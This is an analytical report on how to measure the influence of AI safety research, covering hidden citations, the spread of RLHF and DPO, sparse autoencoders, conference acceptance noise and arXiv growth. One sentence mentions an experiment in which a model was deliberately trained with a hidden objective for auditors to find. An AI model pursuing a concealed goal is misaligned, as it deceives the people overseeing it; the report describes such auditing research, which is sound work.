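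Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers mention a discovery without citing its founding papers, mainly in physics. Their program found phrases that almost always refer to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and identified the papers that researchers cite for it. It then counted a hidden citation whenever a paper contained the phrase but cited none of those founding papers. Across 343 topics, there was about one hidden citation for every ordinary one. A 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The researchers call the figures for single papers provisional, because the program counts hidden citations by topic and then has to divide them among the founding papers.

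The chance that a paper mentioning a discovery also cites its origin fell by about 20% over 20 years. This chance was lower for topics that are mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61) and was almost unrelated to how many citations the topic already had. For most of the topics examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations (mentions that don't cite the origin) came from papers that instead cited another work that cites the origin, usually a book, review or later application. The smaller computer science sample showed much the same pattern, including for deep reinforcement learning.

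A method's citations in a given year equal the number of papers that use it multiplied by the share of those papers that cite the one that introduced it. The figures below, for one very successful method, are invented.

| Years since publication | Papers using the method | Share citing the original paper | Citations that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

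Between the fifth and ninth years, use of the method quadruples while its citations fall by a third. A rival with 700 users, 80% of whom cite it, would get 560 citations in the ninth year and look more influential. The share of users who cite the method falls much faster here than it did on average in physics. At the physics rate, a growing method would keep gaining citations for a long time. The distortion should be worst for the few most widely discussed methods, which evaluators most want to measure.

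### Human feedback, from video games to chatbots

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for doing a task well, so somebody has to define what doing it well means, which is hard for a task like cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty with the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives their makers didn't intend, and proposed learning the reward from people.

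A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) ÷ (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

If the reward model scores behaviour A one point higher than behaviour B, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores. With this method, simulated robots and game-playing programs learned new behaviours from about an hour of human time.

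The 2017 paper acknowledges that others had considered the basic approach, and it names two earlier papers whose approach it follows. It scaled that approach to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Treating it as the origin therefore leaves out some earlier contributors.

Later teams applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained in three steps. First, the model learned to imitate answers written by people. Next, a reward model learned from people's rankings of the model's outputs. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The last two steps are the same as in the 2017 method, except that people judged whole answers instead of video clips. By 2022 the technique was known as reinforcement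 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Citations are unusually informative at this step. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the technique, say that their procedure follows two papers on text from 2019 and 2020, and describe their work as a direct application of RLHF. But citations miss later adoption. A team that trains a chatbot the same way and cites only InstructGPT adds nothing to the 2017 paper's count, although it uses that paper's reward model. OpenAI said in its announcement of ChatGPT, quoted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that it had used the same methods as InstructGPT with small differences in data collection. That was probably the most consequential adoption of any safety method, but citation counts don't include it because the product launch had no reference list.

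*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept reinforcement learning on learned preferences but replaced human labels for harmful answers with the judgments of an AI system, guided by a short list of written principles. The paper cites Christiano and colleagues and says that its method "improves upon, and partially replaces" RLHF. Wu and colleagues allow only one label for each link, so their graph could record the improvement or the replacement, but not both. Semantic Scholar's three labels cover neither.

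### The same idea without reinforcement learning

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and yet its debt to RLHF is exact enough to write down. RLHF on a language model usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref:

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training, KL a measure of how far its answers have moved, and β the strength of the penalty. The model that does best under this rule is

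π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log[π*(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β · log *Z*(*x*)

The 2017 preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The model can then learn directly from each pair of a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, by minimising

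loss = −log σ(β · log[π(*y*_c|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*_c|*x*)] − β · log[π(*y*_r|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*_r|*x*)])

with σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)). The preference formula and the penalty survive, and so does the need for people's comparisons. But a search for papers that run reinforcement learning with a reward model would miss every user of DPO, and most of them have little reason to cite the 2017 paper.

An evaluator can also underestimate a method's influence by looking too early, as would have happened with DPO four months after its paper appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert, DPO produced no clearly impactful models for several months, until a few teams found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it standard in openly published work.

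In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1 combined checkable problems with preference-based reward models. The book's emphasis on open models is natural, since Lambert worked on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu and the makers of the leading closed models publish few details. OpenAI attributes part of the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but that phrase is too vague to show how much of the grading still comes from human comparisons.

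### Was this influence good for safety?

The same RLHF training made models safer in some ways and more useful in others. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. People also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An early reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, remarked that even "purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, and its developers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* cites a later Anthropic result in which RLHF improved nearly all such scores.

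Christiano defended the work in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The best argument in its defence is that harder research needed RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong when people did it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. Constitutional AI gives this argument some support, since one of its stated aims was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AIs. Christiano also argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

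The critics' best argument is that companies were not developing RLHF. One commenter on the post argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. On this view, safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, and ChatGPT drew about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Other commenters pointed out that ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a better underlying model. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%, and another commenter estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought the extra money would have several times the effect of average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

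Much of this depends on whether imitation alone would have been good enough. Ouyang and colleagues provide a rough test by comparing InstructGPT with a baseline that had only been through the imitation step. Hired judges preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. That sizeable advantage counts against the claim that imitation alone would have worked "nearly as well", although a preference between two answers is not the same as a difference in sales. In the thread, people who had compared two commercial versions of GPT-3.5, one with RLHF and one without, disagreed about how much better the RLHF version was.

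Another commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Someone replied that doing something sooner and differently can matter a good deal, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. That seems right, but the dilemma does show that it is inconsistent to credit safety researchers with RLHF's benefits and then dismiss its harms as inevitable.

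The spread of RLHF is strong evidence that safety research can change machine learning, but it doesn't show whether the change was for the better. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a critical review, says that the method "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". A funder could test Christiano's defence by counting the papers that went on to problems RLHF doesn't solve, such as judging answers that people can't check, instead of counting its users.

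### Sparse autoencoders

The neurons inside a language model are hard to interpret, because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these things out. It takes a list *x* of the model's internal values at one point, re-expresses it as a combination of a few entries *f* from a large learned dictionary, and rebuilds the original as *x̂*. A common version minimises

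loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry then represents something a person can recognise, such as a programming language or an insulting tone.

Sparse autoencoders became popular among interpretability researchers after two groups, one of them at Anthropic, applied them to language models in autumn 2023. Within a year, researchers had proposed several improved designs, and Google DeepMind had released more than 400 trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Nearly all of this work came before anyone had shown that sparse autoencoders did a practical task better than simpler tools.

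Several such tests came in early 2025. *AxBench* compared ways of steering a model towards a concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried them on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers trained on the model's internal values. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure at detecting harmful requests and said it was giving the method lower priority. An experiment at Anthropic the same month gave more favourable evidence. Teams searched a model for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into it, and autoencoders were among the tools that helped them find it. The method may be better at suggesting what to look for than at detecting something already specified. These results are for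 designs from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

RLHF and sparse autoencoders could look alike in a citation graph, each with a founding paper, a burst of variants and thousands of references. However, RLHF spread because developers wanted better chatbots, and most of them had no interest in RLHF as a subject. Much of the early work on sparse autoencoders studied the autoencoders themselves. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, a paper that builds a more accurate autoencoder "improves" its predecessor, and a long chain of such papers can form without solving any problem outside autoencoder research. An evaluator can allow for this by separating adopting papers that study the method from those that use it for something else.

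### What software records add

Code can reveal adoption that reference lists leave out, and papers record some of it elsewhere in their text. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) states in a checklist about licences that its code builds on the public repository Safe-RLHF. NeurIPS requires such a checklist, so a program could search thousands of them for a repository's name. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) cites TRL, a popular library for RLHF, but gives a GitHub address instead of a journal or DOI, so citation databases may well miss the reference.

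| Signal | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of a shared library | Somebody's program loads the library | The library may contain many methods |
| Forks, or personal copies of a repository | Somebody wanted their own copy | Many forks never change, and private copies are invisible |
| Downloads of a model or dataset | A person or machine fetched the file | Automated tests fetch it repeatedly, while one download can serve a whole company |
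| Links between papers and code | A paper has public code | The link doesn't show whose method the code runs |

A program can import TRL without using human preferences, because the library has separate tools for DPO, reinforcement learning and plain imitation of examples. Searching code for the name of the DPO tool is more reliable than counting imports. Download counts are also unreliable, because people repackage data. For example, the paper that built on Safe-RLHF trained on a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, and downloads of that version wouldn't appear in the original's total. None of these measures covers the code inside companies, where RLHF had its largest effect.

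Links between papers and code became harder to study in July 2025, when Meta closed Papers with Code, a site that connected papers with their code and kept leaderboards of the best-scoring methods on each task. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), which promotes a competing service, says the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The data survives as a frozen archive, which Coursera's *Papers With Code* also says is still public.

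The archive is good enough for the early history of RLHF and DPO. It stops just as the first practical tests of sparse autoencoders were coming out, so it can't show whether researchers dropped the method afterwards. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers and assemble leaderboards. At launch, the new version covered only high-impact papers that he knew to hold top results, and it ranked papers by how fast their code was gaining GitHub stars. A paper that corrects a reward model but tops no leaderboard would probably not get in.

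Joining the archive to one of these services would therefore produce a sudden change in 2025 unrelated to researchers' behaviour. It is safer to search the full text of papers for code addresses and method names, using the same procedure for the whole period. Running this search on papers from 2024 and comparing the results with the archive would show how much it misses.

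## Acceptance at the major machine learning conferences

Citations and adoption take years to build up, but conferences decide on papers within months. In 2021, NeurIPS closed submissions in late May and announced its decisions in late September. Evaluators therefore rely on acceptance to judge recent safety research. They treat a paper's acceptance as a mark of its quality, and the share of accepted papers about safety as a measure of how far machine learning has taken up the subject. The share is more reliable because it averages over thousands of decisions, while a single decision depends a good deal on luck.

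### How much of the conferences is about safety

A 2026 LessWrong post gives the most complete count of AI safety papers at these conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to AI safety (in the sense of misalignment and the risks of frontier systems), truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety.

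| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the rise. In 2019 the model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly labelled about one paper in 300 as safety. At that rate it would have wrongly labelled about 40 papers in 2026. The error rate could have grown, since many more papers now fall near the border between safety and reliability, and the team doesn't report the model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample. It does publish the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check the labels.

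The definition is a bigger worry because it reflects present concerns about highly capable systems, which few people wrote about in 2019. The model could easily have classified a paper from that year on adversarial images under reliability. Some of the growth may therefore come from researchers describing similar work in newer terms. ETO, using a much broader definition, estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research in both 2017–2022 and 2018–2023. This is consistent with the conference count, in which most of the rise came after 2023.

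The yearly totals also appear to cover only the main tracks. If so, they leave out the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which probably includes many safety benchmarks.

No count of safety papers at NeurIPS 2026 seems to be public yet. The conference runs from 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). The three conferences had similar shares of safety papers in earlier years. If NeurIPS again accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and 8.3% of the accepted papers are about safety, it will add roughly 600 safety papers.

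### Which topics get in

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability had 657 papers, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199 and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check) 164. These six topics made up 89% of the total. The other eleven had 267 papers between them, including 9 on control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it), 5 on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it) and 2 on the welfare of AI systems.

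The smallest figures are the least reliable. A paper that trains a deceptive model and looks for the deception in its internal states could count as a model organism, as interpretability or as scheming, but the language model sorting the papers had to choose one. The team found 101 papers in total on scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. *Whose Safety?*, which also used a language model and a narrow definition, found only 28 in a larger set of papers. The LessWrong count extends to a later date, which probably explains part of the gap, but an evaluator shouldn't read much into the difference between five and fifteen papers on a topic.

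### Growth outside the original community

The team then searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve were, or 16%.

Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, so the totals give a better comparison. Across all years, about 600 of about 2,300 papers had a link to the community. Before 2026 the figure was about 450 of 1,350, or a third. The community's share has since roughly halved, to about 16% in 2026, though the number of papers it backs each year has grown thirtyfold since 2019. The team thinks it missed about 10% of the links, but counting them would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Including organisations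 too new or obscure for the list could change the share more.

Most of the growth has clearly come from people without ties to the established organisations, but it's much less clear that those organisations caused it. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards account for 942 of the 2,328 papers, and anyone who sells a chatbot needs all three. The share of safety papers rose sharply in 2024, when researchers everywhere were working on chatbots, and many of them could have come to these topics without reading earlier safety research. But some of the methods they work on, RLHF above all, came out of that research.

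Someone could separate the two explanations by randomly sampling the 804 papers from 2026 without a link and recording which earlier safety work, if any, each one builds on. The team lists an analysis of citations between the two groups as future work.

### How a conference decides

At NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 without seeing who had written them. A 6 meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and a 5 marginally below it. Authors had a week to answer the reviews, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across area chairs and helped settle borderline cases. Most of the 2,334 accepted papers became posters. The conference chose 260 as spotlights and 55 as oral presentations, which are more prestigious.

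According to NeurIPS, its review process needed 21,921 reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs by 2025. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers tell area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program" and announce a trial in which area chairs write a first assessment before the authors respond.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so acceptance rates computed from the public records are far too high. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a table of submissions by year, gives a rate of 95.46% for 2025, compared with a true rate of 24.5%, because nearly all the papers released for that year were accepted ones.

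### When two committees judged the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives those of the second.

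| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (or authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The expected disagreement comes from a simple formula. If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers at random, they disagree on

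2 × *a* × (1 − *a*)

of them. In 2021 the average acceptance rate for these papers was 22.7%, which gives 35.1%. So the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

The 23% disagreement rate and the finding that half of the accepted papers would have changed come from the same decisions. The first figure is lower because most submissions are rejected, and it includes the many weak papers on which the committees easily agree. The disagreements fall on a much smaller pool of papers that somebody wanted to accept.

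Acceptance still carries information. In 2021 a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. Selection as a spotlight or oral carries very little information. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these categories and agreed on only three, when about one would be expected by chance.

Many of the disagreements were about papers near the threshold. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the chairs of papers with split decisions to explain the disagreement. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair said the other committee was right.

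The experiment had a flaw that probably made the committees look slightly less consistent than they were. Authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and some replied carefully only to the more favourable set. In 50 cases they replied to just one set, though only two of those papers were accepted.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021, and NeurIPS now receives more than three times as many submissions as it did then. Growth alone may not have made reviewing less consistent, since submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments without any visible change in consistency. But reviewers have since begun to use language models, and the effect of that can't be determined from either experiment.

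The noise matters most when an evaluator has few papers to count. Suppose one team's papers each have a 40% chance of acceptance and another's have a 25% chance. If each team submits four papers, the weaker team will have at least as many accepted 46% of the time. With forty submissions each, that happens about 9% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence similarly advised against relying on counts of top conference papers when judging individual researchers, especially early in their careers.

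### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score is a matter of personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + ε*ᵢⱼ*

where *f*ᵢ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε*ᵢⱼ* is that reviewer's own view of that paper. The variances came to 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing the reviewer's general generosity, the shared part is 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of what remains. In the experiment itself, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55.

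Committees can agree without being right, as they point out. Two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly. If reviewers are bound to make mistakes, some inconsistency may be useful, because it keeps the same kind of paper from being rejected every time. That would matter for a small safety topic that most reviewers undervalue, since researchers can resubmit and may get a more sympathetic committee.

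### Do review scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked the citations of its 414 accepted papers. The correlation between review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers had also marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and the correlation for those marks was slightly higher, at 0.16. The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to use.

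They then traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between score and citations. They concluded that the process "was good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Part of the difference is expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

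Rejected papers also often appeared at other venues. Of those traced, 427 had done so, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML and 13 at ICLR. A safety paper rejected by one conference may therefore be counted at another the next year.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers don't. ICML tested this in January 2023 by asking everyone who had submitted more than one paper to rank their submissions. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* that 1,342 researchers ranked 2,592 submissions. They found reliable Semantic Scholar records for 1,527 of these and counted the citations each received between July 2023 and November 2024.

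The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The study then compared the highest and lowest papers by ranking and by review score, using authors with several papers that had received the same decision.

| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted, by final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
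| Rejected, by final review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences by ranking were statistically significant. Among the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 came first on at least one author's list and 14 had the highest initial score among an author's submissions. The conference rejected 7 of the 22. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, came first on its authors' list, but its final review score was 5 and it was accepted only as a poster.

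These results are good evidence that rankings contain information, but they favour rankings over review scores less than the headline result suggests. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for the highest ranked and 6 for the lowest, so a few very popular papers account for most of the doubling in average citations. Su and colleagues also show that one difference is significant and the other isn't, but this doesn't test whether the two differ from each other. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports that 4,505 authors had at least two submissions but only 508 had five or more, so most lists had two to four papers and first place was easy to get.

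Authors might also have created the pattern by promoting their favourites. Su and colleagues found that the favourites went on arXiv at about the same time as the others, with average dates of 4 and 8 March, and kept their lead when self-citations were excluded. The favourites were also ahead in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have led to new papers citing them. Earlier publicity could still explain that lead, since more than half of the submissions were on arXiv before the reviews came out.

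A ranking compares one author's papers with each other, so a funder can't use it to judge which of two groups does better work. It could help a funder decide which of a grantee's papers to read, though grantees might rank differently once money depended on it. ICML faces the same difficulty, since it planned to use the rankings in its 2026 decisions. The conference can reduce the temptation to lie by adjusting scores only enough to make them fit the author's order. If an author ranks a paper that scored 4 above one that scored 6, both scores become 5. Under certain assumptions, authors then do best by ranking honestly. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the experiment, suggests also asking authors which of their papers are in their top 30% or 50% for long-term impact, separately from quality.

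Authors can misjudge their own papers, however. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, they typically put their chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time.

### Does acceptance cause citations?

Accepted papers get more citations than rejected ones. This may be because reviewers pick the better papers or because the conference brings them readers. An evaluator can use acceptance to predict influence without knowing which explanation is right. But if the conference itself attracts citations, an evaluator who counts both acceptance and citations in a paper's favour is partly counting acceptance twice.

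*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) compared review scores at ICLR 2020 with citations per day. The correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, but 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. The researchers conclude that most of the overall relationship comes from exposure at the conference. Exposure is a plausible cause, but the lower correlations within groups are weak evidence for it, because splitting papers by decision also narrows the range of scores in each group. That would lower both correlations even if exposure had no effect on citations.

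*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) had the same problem when comparing whole conferences. More selective conferences had higher median citations, but authors who expect little interest in a paper may send it somewhere less competitive. The researchers say that finding out whether selectivity itself raises citations would require a conference to accept some papers at random, a trial they can't run.

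The NeurIPS experiments were close to such a trial. The organisers chose at random which papers two committees would review, and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw. In 2021 this let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. If acceptance brings citations, the 882 papers with two chances should have slightly more citations on average than the 7,883 with one. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The difference would be hard to detect, since the second chance changed the outcome for only about one paper in ten, but adding the 2014 papers would help a little.

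### Early posting on arXiv

Posting a preprint before the decision also goes with more citations. Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, studied 4,392 papers that leading computer science conferences published between 2007 and 2016 and that were also on arXiv. They counted as early any paper posted up to 28 days after the submission deadline, which should fall before the decision. They then modelled the number of citations in the following calendar year as

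E[citations] = exp(*w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where the *x*ᵢ describe the paper, including its conference, the highest h-index among its authors, how long it had been on arXiv, and whether its authors had posted it early. The weight for early posting was 0.503, and exp(0.503) is 1.65, so early papers had 65% more citations than similar papers posted later. The plausible range runs from 41% to 94%.

All of these papers were accepted somewhere, so acceptance doesn't explain the 65%. Feldman and colleagues warn that posting may not be the cause either. They couldn't measure how good a paper was or where its authors worked, and researchers may be quicker to post work they are proud of. *The effect of 'Open Access' upon citation impact* (Moed, 2007) found evidence of a head start in physics. Papers on arXiv collected citations about six months sooner than others, which was also the typical gap between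 posting and journal publication.

Comparing citations across conferences can be misleading. In the same model, with similar authors and timing, a NeurIPS paper had about 1.9 times as many citations as one at AAAI, and a paper at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, had more than four times as many. Much of CVPR's lead probably reflects how many people work on computer vision, and it may have little to do with the quality of the papers.

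Early posting seems to help a paper's chances of acceptance less than it helps its citations. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that posting early may have a small effect on acceptance, with no significant difference between famous and little-known authors. They used later citations to adjust for quality. If papers posted early were also cited more, they took this as a sign that those papers were better to begin with and lowered the estimate. But if early posting itself attracts citations, this adjustment removes too much, and the true effect on acceptance is larger than the estimate.

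If a company posts a paper on arXiv in January and a university group waits for the conference decision in September to post its own, the two papers can have quite different citation counts even if they are equally useful. An evaluator comparing safety papers from one conference should therefore look up when each first appeared on arXiv.

### Which safety work do reviewers favour?

The topic counts don't show acceptance rates, because they include only accepted papers. The 9 control papers might have come from 200 submissions or from 15. There may be so few because control researchers prefer to publish on forums or company websites, or because the topic is too new.

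There are some hints about how papers based on argument or theory fare. In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers to consider whether a submission was "a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper", which probably put conceptual work on alignment at a disadvantage. In 2025 the conference opened a separate track for position papers. It received nearly 700 submissions, gave 496 of them full consideration and accepted 40, or 8% of the 496 (NeurIPS, 2025).

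Su and colleagues argue that many reviewers are junior and tend to reward measurable gains over wider significance. If they are right, a paper presenting a new attack with a higher success rate should be accepted more easily than one on how to argue that a system is safe. That would fit the large numbers for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but those numbers could also be large because more people work on these topics.

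Reviewers also seem to favour papers that cite them. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) examined submissions to ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, and found that citing a reviewer can noticeably improve a paper's chances. Safety papers that mostly cite other safety papers could therefore be less likely to be accepted when their reviewers come from elsewhere in machine learning, and more likely when the reviewers come from the same small community. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

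ICLR is the best place to compare acceptance rates by topic, because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Someone could run the LessWrong team's classifier on every ICLR submission and compare acceptance rates and review scores. This would work for interpretability and alignment training, which have hundreds of papers, but would reveal little about control. If reviewers accept 30% of control papers, 9 acceptances imply only about 30 submissions, and the estimated rate could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction. For topics that small, asking researchers where they sent their papers and what the reviewers objected to would be more useful.

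## How counts get inflated

Safety papers can gain citations without having more influence. There may be more papers to cite them, a language model may have picked the references, or somebody may have bought citations.

### More papers, more references

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on its blog. Growth was about 9.6% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. To see how this affects citation counts, divide the references in new papers by the number of earlier papers that could receive them:

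references per earlier paper = (new papers × references in each) ÷ earlier papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 44.1 million references from 1.47 million arXiv preprints, or about 30 each. If arXiv had always grown at a steady yearly rate *g*, each year's new papers would contain 30 × *g* references for each earlier paper. At 9.6% growth, that is 2.9 references a year, however large arXiv becomes, because the number of earlier papers grows as fast as the number of references. Counts inflate when growth speeds up, as it has since 2024.

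| | At the September 2024 rate | At the September 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| New papers in a year | 247,000 | 484,000 |
| Earlier papers | 2.57 million | 3.16 million |
| References in the new papers | 7.4 million | 14.5 million |
| References per earlier paper | 2.9 | 4.6 |

The average earlier paper could therefore receive about 60% more citations a year in 2026 than in 2024, even if it was no more useful. The calculation assumes that every reference points to another arXiv paper, which makes the figures for both years too high but hardly affects their ratio. It also counts submissions, and arXiv now rejects a larger share of them, so the true rise is probably somewhat smaller.

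Longer reference lists currently add little to citation counts. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) extracted the references from papers at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and their workshops. The total rose by 51% between 2024 and 2025, from 295,723 to 445,933, mostly because the number of papers rose by 47%. The average list grew only from 40.9 references to 42.0.

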